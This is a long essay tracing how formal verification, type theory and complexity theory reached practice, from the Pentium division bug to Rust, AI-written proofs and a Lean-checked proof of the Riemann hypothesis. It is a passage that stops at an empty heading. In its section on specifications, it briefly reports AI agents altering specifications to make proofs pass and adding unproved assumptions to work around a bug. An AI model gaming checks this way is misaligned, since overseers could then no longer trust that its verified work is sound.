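Chip makers had a stronger reason than programmers to pay for proofs, because they can't easily repair a chip after selling it. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374, when the answer is about 1.33382. The error occurred because five entries were missing from a table on the chip. Intel estimated that it would affect about one in nine billion random divisions, so ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal it. The company set aside $475 million, mainly to replace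 the chips.

AMD soon commissioned a machine-checked proof of the division method in its new processor. Intel expanded its verification work, and in 2009 its engineers reported that formal verification had replaced much of the testing of the part of the Core i7 that carries out calculations. Chip designers could buy model checkers by the late 1990s, a lag of about 17 years from 1981. Some of that time was spent making model checking work on large designs, and managers then learned from the Pentium error how much a missed bug could cost.

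Formal verification took longer to become useful for software. One early success was the safety software for Line 14, a driverless line of the Paris Metro. Engineers developed the software with the B method, whose rules derive from Hoare's. The line opened in 1998, 29 years after Hoare's paper.

Ordinary software was harder because it relies on pointers, variables that hold the address of a cell in memory. If x and y hold the same address, writing through x also changes what the program reads through y. With 100 pointers, a proof in Hoare's original style may have to rule out 4,950 such coincidences. Around 2001 John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic to avoid this. It adds the statement P * Q, which means that memory divides into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one and Q true of the other. Its most important rule says that

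if {P} S {Q}, then {P * R} S {Q * R}

provided that S doesn't change any variable that R mentions. If S needs only the memory that P describes, then whatever was true of the rest of memory stays true. A tool can therefore analyze one procedure at a time and ignore the millions of lines around it.

O'Hearn, Dino Distefano and Cristiano Calcagno built a company on this idea, and Facebook bought it in 2013. Their tool, Infer, looks for errors such as memory leaks whenever a programmer changes an app. Facebook released it as free software in 2015, 14 years after the first papers on separation logic. Distefano, O'Hearn and two colleagues later wrote that programmers fixed about 70 percent of the errors Infer reported in new code during review, but almost none of those it listed overnight. Infer uses the logic to find likely bugs quickly, not to prove that an app is correct.

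In 2011 Amazon's engineers began using TLA+ to find design errors in its cloud services. Leslie Lamport had developed this language in the 1990s from a form of temporal logic, and the engineers used it to describe how thousands of machines should cooperate. A model checker found a design error in the database DynamoDB that extensive reviews and testing had missed. The error could lose data, but only after a sequence of 35 steps. A TLA+ description covers only the design, so programmers can still introduce errors when they write the code. By 2022 Amazon was also using automated reasoning roughly a billion times a day, mostly to check who can access customers' data.

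The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020), a report on how computing research reaches industry, lists formal methods among the fields that revived after a slow period. It attributes the revival to better tools and users' growing awareness that formal analysis can prevent attacks and losses. Both were necessary, since the Pentium error would have done little for model checking in 1984, when the tools could handle only small designs.

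### CompCert and seL4

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France proved that it preserves the meaning of C programs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates it to 2005 and counts it among the first major successes in verifying large software. According to Dafny, its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. It has been on sale since 2015, mostly for safety-critical equipment. Most programmers still use unverified compilers that produce faster code.

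seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with each other. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that its C code does exactly what its specification says. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the cost as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, which is 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At 435 lines a year, one person would need more than two thousand years to verify a program of a million lines. The team estimated that a similar kernel would take much less time, because nearly half the effort had gone into reusable tools and methods.

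The seL4 proof was useful before it was finished. The team had found 16 defects in the C code through testing, and they found another 144 while trying to prove the code correct.

Code with a full proof of correctness reached ordinary users in 2017, when Mozilla added a verified encryption routine to Firefox. This was 48 years after Hoare's paper. Chrome soon added verified code of its own. Encryption code was a good place to start because it is short, rarely changes and has an exact mathematical specification.

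### Bugs in verified systems

The best early test of a verified program came in 2011. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, and used it to find over 325 bugs in compilers. In the verified compiler CompCert, they found bugs only in parts that had no proof, including the part that first reads the source code. After about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong translations in the verified part. They found wrong translations in every other compiler they tested.

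Pedro Fonseca and colleagues got a similar result in 2017 with three verified systems for coordinating several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong answers to users. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the disk, and none was in the verified protocols.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a compression program that ten AI agents had built and verified in Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs. The central theorem is that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original. Another AI agent, which had not been told about the proofs, ran the program on random inputs 105 million times and found no memory errors in the program's own code. But it found that a 156-byte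 file could crash the archive reader, which nobody had verified. The same kind of file could also cause a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on. Such an overflow can let an attacker take control of a program.

A proof can also assume too much about the hardware. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let programs read memory they had no permission to read. seL4's proof assumes the processor works correctly and doesn't model the timing effects that the attack exploits, so seL4 needed a patch for affected chips, as other kernels did.

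These cases are strong evidence that proofs prevent the errors they cover, at least in small, carefully written systems. They also show why "verified" alone is a poor description of a product. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out that people use the term for many different things and that verified systems can still have bugs.

### Proofs written by AI

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced the largest set of program proofs so far. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The researchers included Distefano, a co-founder of the company behind Infer.

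The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which runs small test programs on many random inputs to find crashes. The researchers restated these tests as theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 test programs that no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, which is too many to test.

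The work took a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The checker was Rocq, formerly called Coq, which Leroy had used for CompCert. A program of 18,000 processor instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

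The theorems have several limits:

- They apply to the ways in which the test programs call a library. Another program might call it differently.
- They concern programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few personal computers use, with a simplified model of the Linux operating system. They don't cover programs that run several threads at once, load code while running, or run on faulty hardware.
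- Claude patched some of the bugs before proving the result, so some theorems don't apply to the version that people already had installed.
- Not crashing is a weak requirement. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input could meet it, unless an assertion in the test caught the mistake.

Claude proved stronger properties in a few cases. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a common compression method, follows the published standard. Claude also wrote and verified an interpreter for part of the Python programming language. The interpreter's results matched those of the usual one on 99.95 percent of 1.7 million random programs, and the differences were known edge cases.

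Other projects show the same fall in effort for complete systems. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel from MIT with 6,657 lines of code. The proof took 102 days, including developing the framework. The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years is rough because the two teams proved different things. xv6 uses several processor cores at once, which makes proofs much harder, but its proof doesn't yet show that programs always make progress or that one program can't leak data to another.

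The xv6 proof is 1.6 million lines long, about 240 for each line of code, or ten times seL4's ratio. AI agents can spell out every step instead of using general proof routines, and *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* explains that this makes the proofs faster to check. When the researchers changed the kernel and recompiled it, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. Constant change, which De Millo and colleagues had considered a fundamental obstacle to verification, may come to matter only because it adds to the cost of computing.

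*SafeJIT* (2026) describes a smaller project with even less human work. Over four weeks, one researcher guided AI agents as they wrote and verified an engine that translates programs into machine code while those programs run. The agents made 1,395 of the 1,411 changes to the code. They also adapted the proof to x86-64, the processor design that most personal computers use, in about three days. Around the same time, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported what the companies involved believe is the first published proof covering the entire run of an ordinary Linux program on x86-64.

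### The cost of specifications

Even the specification of the summing loop is incomplete. It requires only that s = n(n + 1)/2 at the end, so the program "n := 0; s := 0" meets it without adding anything up. The specification should also have required that n keep its original value. A proof checker can't detect this kind of mistake, because the proof is valid.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and to models of how a system behaves. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but their examples support it. In one, an AI system had to translate into formal language the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. Because no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the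 false statement became a provable theorem.

The xv6 project had similar problems. Early on, agents sometimes changed a specification to make the proof easier, until the researchers put specifications and proofs in separate files. One agent worked around a bug without noticing it, by changing the kernel and adding an unproved assumption. Late in the project, the researchers discovered that their theorem about recovering from power failures was empty because it assumed every restart began with a brand-new disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that they hadn't read in full. Revising specifications was the slowest part of the work, and the instructions Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote for the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

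People also make mistakes when they write specifications. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports using AI agents to examine a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, each with a formal specification written by a person. The agents found arguably wrong specifications for 80 of the problems, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. The best agent wrote a valid specification for 98.8 percent of the problems, although validity depended mostly on the agents' own judgment, which the researchers inspected. So on small, clearly described tasks, AI may already write specifications better than people.

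Results for larger or less clearly described systems are worse. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which AI systems wrote TLA+ descriptions of existing software. Nearly all of the descriptions were grammatically correct, but they scored only about 46 percent for agreement with what the software does. In one case Claude described a well-known protocol from the research literature instead of the program it had been given. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that when the code contained an error, AI systems sometimes wrote specifications that matched the faulty code instead of the stated requirement, so a proof would have certified the faulty code as correct.

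*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) identifies the effort of writing specifications as the basic constraint on using verification. That now seems right for programs whose purpose is hard to state, but many useful properties are easy to specify. For example, a library should not crash, decompression should undo compression, and a faster routine should give the same results as the slow one it replaces. Anthropic and Theorem could verify 123 libraries quickly partly because OSS-Fuzz had already supplied a test for each and "no crash" means the same thing in all of them.

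For most business software, by contrast, users may not agree on what the program should do. This problem is worse for proposals to verify that an AI system will behave well. Proofs that take little effort can still help by exposing vague requirements early. The xv6 researchers sometimes had an agent attempt a proof they expected to fail, because they could tell from where it got stuck which case their specification had missed.

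## Type theory in programming languages and proof assistants

Most programmers never prove their code correct, but many run a weaker check, called type checking, every day. A type describes what kind of value an expression has, such as a number, a piece of text, or a function from numbers to text. A type checker rejects a program that tries to divide text by a number. The theory behind type checking began in logic, before electronic computers existed. It now supports both everyday programming languages and proof assistants, which people use to write machine-checked proofs.

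### A repair to logic

In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the logic that Gottlob Frege had proposed as a foundation for arithmetic. The contradiction involves the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. If this set contains itself, then by definition it doesn't, and if it doesn't, then it does. In 1908 Russell published a fix that gave everything a type. In a simplified form, individuals have the lowest type, sets of individuals have the next, and a set can contain only things of the type just below its own. "This set contains itself" is then ungrammatical, so nobody can state the paradox.

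In 1940 Alonzo Church rebuilt the theory around functions. If a and b are types, then a → b is the type of functions that take an a and return a b. These are simple types, and most languages with a type checker include some form of them.

The arrow in a function's type corresponds exactly to "implies" in logic. Haskell Curry noticed part of this correspondence in 1934, and William Howard worked it out more fully in notes that circulated from 1969. If we know that A implies B and that B implies C, we can prove that A implies C by assuming A, using the first fact to get B, and using the second to get C. If A, B and C are instead types, and we have a function f of type A → B and a function g of type B → C, then the program that takes x and returns g(f(x)) has type A → C. The input x corresponds to the assumption, and each function call corresponds to using one of the known facts.

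A program can be read as a proof, and its type as the statement it proves. A type checker can therefore also check proofs, provided the language rules out functions that call themselves forever. In an ordinary language, such a function can have any type, so it would "prove" any statement.

### Inferring types

In the 1970s Robin Milner's group at Edinburgh was building LCF, a program that helped people write proofs, and designed the language ML to control it. ML's type system ensured that only the functions that carried out rules of logic could produce a value of type "theorem", so a mistake elsewhere couldn't create a false theorem. Milner also wanted to spare programmers from writing types everywhere, and in 1978 he published an algorithm that works them out.

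Take the function that applies f twice, so that twice(f)(x) = f(f(x)). The algorithm finds its type as follows.

1. Give x the unknown type a and f the unknown type t.
2. The inner call applies f to x. So t must be a → b for some type b, and f(x) has type b.
3. The outer call applies f to f(x). So t must also be b → c, where c is the type of the result.
4. Since a → b and b → c are the same type, a = b and b = c.

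The function f therefore has type a → a, and twice has type

(a → a) → a → a

Nothing determines the type a, so twice works for every type. Applying it to a function that doubles numbers gives a function that multiplies them by four. If a programmer passes it a function that turns numbers into text, the algorithm reports an error because "number" and "text" would have to be the same type.

Roger Hindley had published essentially the same result in 1969, as a contribution to logic, but Milner didn't know of it, so type inference would probably have reached programmers at about the same time without Hindley's paper. In 1990 theorists proved that the algorithm needs exponential time on some programs. ML programmers had by then used it for over a decade without much trouble, because the programs people write rarely have the enormous types that make it slow.

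Haskell, first defined in 1990, extended Milner's system. *Influences*, Rust's official list of its sources, lists two languages in the ML family as sources of its type inference. Java used a different part of the theory for its generics, which let a programmer write one kind of list that works for any type of element, as twice works for any a. Martin Odersky and Philip Wadler built an experimental version in 1997, and generics became part of Java in 2004, 26 years after Milner's paper. Java would almost certainly have acquired something similar anyway, since Ada and C++ already had type parameters.

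The theorists did improve the design. In 1999 Wadler and two colleagues proved, for a small core of Java with generics, that a program that passes the type checks can't treat a value of one type as another when it runs. In 2016 Nada Amin and Ross Tate showed that the full language lacks this guarantee by finding a short program that passes Java's type checks and then fails with a type error when it runs.

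### Ownership and lifetimes

Ordinary logic lets us use an assumption as often as we like. In 1987 Jean-Yves Girard published linear logic, in which each assumption must be used exactly once. From "I have a dollar", "a dollar buys coffee" and "a dollar buys tea", ordinary logic lets us conclude that I can buy both drinks, while linear logic allows only one. In 1990 Philip Wadler applied this idea to programming with linear types, whose values a program must use exactly once. Affine types allow at most one use.

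These rules suit computer memory, which a program must release after use. In C and C++, the programmer decides when to release it. If the program releases memory too early, an old pointer may lead to unrelated data, and attackers use such errors to take control of devices. Java prevents this error with a garbage collector, which finds unused memory while the program runs, but the collector uses time and memory that an operating system often can't spare.

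In 1994 Mads Tofte and Jean-Pierre Talpin described another solution. The compiler assigns values to regions, the program frees each region all at once, and every pointer's type records which region it points into. Around 2002 researchers at AT&T and Cornell built Cyclone, a safe dialect of C. *The Fascinating Influence of Cyclone* explains that the language combined regions with unique pointers, an application of linear logic, and that almost nobody used it.

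Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, uses both ideas. Its compiler rejects this program:

```
let a = String::from("hello");
let b = a;
println!("{a}");
```

In Rust, every piece of memory has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope. The second line moves the text from a to b, so a no longer owns anything when the third line tries to print it. If both owned the text, the program would free it twice.

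Programs would be tedious to write if every function had to take ownership and hand it back, so Rust also lets code borrow a value through a reference. The compiler then has to check that no reference outlasts the value, and it rejects this program too:

```
let r;
{
    let s = String::from("hello");
    r = &s;
}
println!("{r}");
```

The variable s goes out of scope at the closing inner brace, so r would point to freed memory. A reference's lifetime is the part of the program in which it must remain valid. Lifetimes resemble regions, but *On Memory Management and Rust* (2017) points out that regions alone allow several pointers to modify the same data. Rust allows a value to have either any number of read-only references or a single reference that can change it.

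### What Rust's designers drew on

Graydon Hoare (not Tony Hoare) began Rust in 2006 as a hobby and wasn't trying to apply new theory. *Rust history* summarizes a 2010 talk in which he recommended reusing approaches that had worked in past languages. In InfoQ's *Interview on Rust, a Systems Programming Language Developed by Mozilla* (2012), he spoke of reviving ideas from the late 1970s and early 1980s. Rust still had a garbage collector at the time of the interview.

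Graydon Hoare (2025) recalls in *10 Years of Stable Rust* that the version of Rust from 2006 to 2009 had "essentially no type checker at all". The team that Mozilla began paying for in 2009 brought in the theory. One member, Niko Matsakis, proposed in *Rust with Pointer Lifetimes* that the type system should track how long each pointer is valid. The proposal describes borrowing as a more general form of a construct from Wadler's work on linear types, and its unique pointers resemble those in Philipp Haller's research on Scala. Hoare writes that Rust's later memory model derives directly from decades of academic research and from Cyclone.

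Rust's official list of influences is more mixed. The list attributes region-based memory management to Cyclone and to ML Kit, which implements Tofte and Talpin's ideas, but it attributes moving values and smart pointers, which free memory automatically, to C++. It doesn't include linear types.

Rust might therefore have taken ownership from C++ without any work in logic, but it probably would not have gotten the checking of borrowed references that way. *Second-Class References* quotes Hoare, Rust's founder, as having wanted references only for passing arguments to functions, which would have made most of the lifetime rules unnecessary. If Rust had been left to him, it would probably have been simpler, relied more on garbage collection, and been less useful for operating systems.

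The theory was also a small part of the cost of developing Rust. Dozens of engineers spent about a decade working on the language and a browser engine written in it. Levien (2025), in *How Rust won*, attributes Rust's success to consistently good execution and a strong community as well as to affine types. Rust 1.0 came 28 years after linear logic and 21 years after Tofte and Talpin's paper. Android's support for Rust, which began in 2021, is a better marker of wide use and gives lags of 34 and 27 years.

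Ideas have since moved in the other direction. Haskell gained linear types, but nobody knew whether a language like it could safely support Rust's form of borrowing until *Pure Borrow* (Matsushita and Ishii, 2026) showed that it could.

### Memory-safety bugs in Android

Google has published the most detailed figures on what happens when a large project moves away from C and C++. The figures are counts of vulnerabilities, which are bugs an attacker could exploit.

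| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected in September) | 24% |
| 2025 | not given | below 20% |

The fall is large, but Rust can't account for most of its first half. According to Google (2022), Android 13 was the first version in which most new code was in a memory-safe language, yet Rust made up only 21 percent of the new code in C, C++ and Rust. Most of the new memory-safe code was therefore in Java and Kotlin, which rely on garbage collection, a technique John McCarthy invented around 1959, long before linear logic.

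Google was also improving its defenses for C and C++ during these years. It introduced a memory allocator that makes errors harder to exploit, equipped devices with tools that detect memory errors, and tested more code with random inputs. Google acknowledged that correlation doesn't prove causation, but argued that other projects had adopted the same defenses without a comparable change.

The memory-safety share also exaggerates the early improvement. The published numbers imply that other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 150 in 2022, which would have lowered the share even if the number of memory errors had stayed the same.

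The count fell fast even though most of Android was still in C and C++. Google (2024) explains this by the age of the code. Most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer per line than new code. A project can therefore reduce its count quickly by writing new code in a safe language, even if it leaves its old code alone. This supports the view that the change of language mattered, but the explanation applies equally to new code written in Java.

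The evidence for Rust itself comes from comparing it with C and C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports one memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, which Google caught before release. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million lines, a rate 5,000 times as high. Even if five more were still hidden in the Rust code, the ratio would be over 800. The comparison is biased toward Rust, because the Rust code is newer, so attackers have had less time to study it, and because the older code was written without today's tools. These differences could easily make the ratio several times larger, but hardly hundreds of times larger.

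Rust's guarantee does not cover some low-level operations that the compiler cannot check. Programmers have to put these in blocks marked "unsafe", which hold about 4 percent of Android's Rust code. A mistake in one of these blocks can break the guarantee for the safe code around it. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) describes memory-safety bugs in Rust's standard libraries, including some that ordinary safe code can trigger.

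Later counts may not be comparable with the table. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports ten times as many fixes in one month as a typical month had in 2022. The number of known bugs depends on how hard people look for them, and a jump that large is unlikely to mean the code became ten times worse.

### Whether static types reduce bugs

Rust and C++ are both statically typed, meaning the compiler checks types before the program runs. Android's experience therefore doesn't show whether static typing is better than checking types while the program runs, as Python and JavaScript do.

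Controlled experiments have found modest benefits from type checking. In 1998 Lutz Prechelt and Walter Tichy had 40 programmers, mostly doctoral students, each write one program with a C compiler that checked function arguments and another with a compiler that didn't. The finished programs had significantly fewer argument errors when the compiler had checked for them. In 2010 Stefan Hanenberg had 49 students write a parser in a new language, with or without static types, and found no benefit in development time. Hanenberg and colleagues later found that static types helped people use unfamiliar code and fix type errors, but didn't help them fix errors in a program's logic.

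Large surveys have been less reliable. In 2014 Baishakhi Ray and colleagues examined 729 projects on GitHub and reported that static typing was associated with somewhat fewer defects. Emery Berger and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2019 and found that only four languages had a statistically significant association with defects, and that those effects were tiny. Some files that the original study had counted as TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, contained translations of a program's menus into other human languages.

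In 2017, Zheng Gao, Christian Bird and Earl Barr studied individual bugs rather than comparing whole projects. They took 400 bugs that programmers had already fixed in JavaScript projects, went back to the faulty code and added type annotations. Each of two type checkers would have caught about 15 percent of the bugs. This probably underestimates the total benefit, because programmers find many type errors before they publish any code.

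Ordinary static types seem to prevent a limited share of bugs. Rust's effect is much larger because its rules target one well-defined kind of error that C and C++ do little to prevent. Beyond security, Google claimed only a smoother development process. For medium and large changes, Android's developers rolled back Rust code about a quarter as often as C++ code. Many of the same engineers write both languages, but some of the difference may come from which components they chose to write in Rust.

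### Types that depend on values

Simple types can describe a list of numbers but not a list of exactly three numbers. In the early 1970s Per Martin-Löf developed a theory in which types can depend on values, called dependent types. If Vec n is the type of lists of length n, then a function that joins two lists can have the type

Vec m → Vec n → Vec (m + n)

and the type checker will reject a version that loses an element.

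Dependent types also extend the match between programs and proofs to statements about every natural number. A proof that some property holds for all n is a function that takes n and returns a proof for that n. For example, suppose we define addition by the rules m + 0 = m and m + (k + 1) = (m + k) + 1, and want to prove that 0 + n = n. When n is 0, the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. When n is k + 1, the second rule turns 0 + (k + 1) into (0 + k) + 1. The function calls itself on k to get a proof that 0 + k = k, and adding 1 to both sides gives (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1. Mathematicians call this induction, and in a proof assistant it is a function that calls itself on smaller numbers until it reaches zero.

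Martin-Löf's first version, from 1971, included a type of all types. Girard showed that this led to a contradiction much like Russell's, and later versions arrange types in levels, as Russell had done. In the mid-1980s Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet combined dependent types with a powerful form of the polymorphism in ML. Their calculus of constructions became the basis of Coq. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013, uses a related theory. The compiler CompCert may have been the first commercial product to rely on this line of work. It went on sale in 2015, about 30 years after the calculus of constructions and over 40 after Martin-Löf's first version. Most programmers still use languages without dependent types.

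### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

De Moura intended Lean for software, but mathematicians took it up and in 2017 started Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proofs. In September 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and had formulated its results fully in Lean.

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. At 40 lines a page and a page a minute, reading it would take about 885 eight-hour days. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after people had checked four things:

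- The statement is right. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted. It came from the project that Loeffler and Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same raw proof.
- The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
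- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent.

The checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with them.

Specifications are the weak point of verified software, but here the specification was short and its meaning was settled. The hypothesis is that every complex number at which the zeta function equals 0, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. A mathematician can compare that statement with the formal version, including the definitions it relies on, without reading any of the 17 million lines.

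The field's founders foresaw part of this. Nicolaas de Bruijn designed the language Automath in 1967 so that computers could check mathematics. Martin-Löf, however, wanted a foundation for constructive mathematics, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false. Mathlib uses that assumption freely. Nobody in the 1970s was planning for a community to certify a proof before anyone had read it through.

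Dependent types were probably not essential to this success. Isabelle, the proof assistant the seL4 team used, is based on Church's simple types, as is HOL Light. In 2014 Thomas Hales and colleagues used both to complete a machine-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Dependent types make much of modern mathematics easier to state, which helps explain why mathematicians chose Lean and why Mathlib had the right definitions ready. Without Martin-Löf's theory, they might well have built a comparable library on simple types, with more effort. A small, trusted proof checker, an idea these systems share with Milner's LCF, seems to have mattered more to the certification than dependent types did.

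## Complexity theory, from NP-completeness to the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Complexity theory studies how much time and memory a problem requires, whatever program is used to solve it. Because of NP-completeness, the field's best-known idea, many programmers came to believe that thousands of practical problems have no fast exact solution. Programs now solve large instances of some of those problems every day, and theorists still can't fully explain why this works. In October 2026 AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind much of the newer theory, with no visible effect on engineering.

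### P, NP and NP-completeness

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The theorist Lance Fortnow's Computational Complexity post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, which theorists call a clique. A computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs of people to check a proposed clique, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

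Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether NP contains anything else.

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability (SAT). A program that checks a proposed solution runs for a polynomial number of steps, so a formula of polynomial length can describe the whole run. The formula has a variable for each bit of memory at each step, and it is true only if each step follows correctly from the one before. Some assignment makes the formula true exactly when some proposed solution passes the check. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time.

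Richard Karp showed in 1972 that 21 problems are NP-complete, including versions of scheduling and packing. Leonid Levin published similar results in the Soviet Union in 1973 without knowing of Cook's, so the idea would probably have appeared at about the same time without Cook.

One of Karp's reductions turns SAT into the search for a clique. SAT formulas usually consist of clauses, each of which needs at least one true entry. For example:

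(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

1. Draw a point for each entry in each clause. This formula gives six points.
2. Link two points if they are in different clauses and don't contradict each other. The point for x gets links to z, "not y" and "not z", but not to "not x".
3. Look for a clique with as many points as there are clauses, in this case three.

The points x, z and "not y" form such a clique, and making x and z true and y false satisfies the formula. For any formula, a clique with as many points as there are clauses has one point in each clause, and its points never contradict each other, so they can all be true at once. Conversely, an assignment that satisfies the formula makes at least one entry true in every clause, and those entries form a clique. A formula with 100 clauses of three entries gives a network of only 300 points, so a fast method for finding cliques would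 give a fast method for SAT, and therefore for every problem in NP.

### Giving up on exact answers

In 1979 Michael Garey and David Johnson published a handbook that listed over 300 NP-complete problems. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow recalls the handbook's famous cartoon, in which an employee who can't find a fast method tells the boss that a crowd of famous computer scientists couldn't either. Fortnow writes that the implication was that "you should give up".

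NP-completeness became widely known. Christos Papadimitriou estimated in 1997 that about 6,000 papers a year had "NP-complete" in their title, abstract or keywords, more than had "compiler" or "database". That count doesn't measure how many decisions the idea changed.

Compilers are a more direct example of NP-completeness bearing on a practical decision. A processor holds the values it is working on in a small number of registers, and two variables can't share a register if the program needs both at once. Assigning registers is therefore like coloring the points of a network, where each point is a variable and linked points must have different colors. In 1981 Gregory Chaitin and colleagues at IBM showed that any network can arise from some program, which makes the problem NP-complete. They also used a quick approximate method, and compiler writers relied on similar methods for decades.

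Around 2005 several research groups noticed a way to avoid the difficulty Chaitin's theorem had identified. Many compilers already rewrote programs so that each variable gets its value at only one place in the text, and the networks that arise from such programs are always easy to color exactly. Deciding which values to move to memory when the registers run out is still hard. Chaitin's theorem was correct, but it may have discouraged people from looking for this approach.

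### SAT solvers

Programs for SAT are older than the theory of NP-completeness. Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published a procedure in 1960, and Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland improved it in 1962. The improved version, DPLL, starts by guessing a value for one variable. If all but one of the entries in a clause are then false, the last must be true, which may force the values of other variables. If all the entries in a clause are false, the solver undoes its latest guess and tries the opposite value.

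In 1996 João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah described GRASP, a solver that also learns from its failures. Suppose that a long formula contains these three clauses:

1. not a, or not c, or d
2. not c, or e
3. not d, or not e

The solver guesses that a is true, then b, then c. Clause 1 now forces d to be true and clause 2 forces e to be true, so clause 3 fails. GRASP traces the reasons backwards. Clause 3 failed because of d and e. The value of d came from a and c, and the value of e came from c alone. So a and c can't both be true, whatever b is, and the solver adds a new clause to the formula:

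not a, or not c

It then returns directly to the point where it had guessed only a, and the new clause makes c false. DPLL keeps no record of why a guess failed, so if it had guessed 20 irrelevant variables between a and c, it could run into the same failure 2²⁰ (about a million) times.

Roberto Bayardo and Robert Schrag built a solver with a similar method at about the same time. In 2001, a group at Princeton published Chaff, which was 10 to 100 times faster on difficult formulas. Solvers typically spent about 90 percent of their time following forced consequences. Chaff watches only two entries in each clause and skips the clause until one of them becomes false, because a clause with two open entries can't force anything. It also guesses variables from recently learned clauses first. These improvements came from measuring where the time went, and no theorem predicted how well they would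 work.

Chip designers soon used such solvers to look for errors in circuits, on formulas that can have more than a million variables. Ordinary computer users got them as well. In about 2006 researchers proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a Linux system can install a given set of software packages. In 2008, 12 years after GRASP, the makers of openSUSE, a version of Linux, put a SAT solver into its installer to solve this problem exactly rather than approximately. Fortnow now describes NP-completeness as a starting point for trying other approaches.

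Chip designers would probably have had SAT solvers even without Cook's theorem, since DPLL does not depend on it and circuits are easy to write as formulas. The theorem's contribution was to show that a good SAT solver could also be used to solve thousands of other problems.

### Vardi's complaint and the replies

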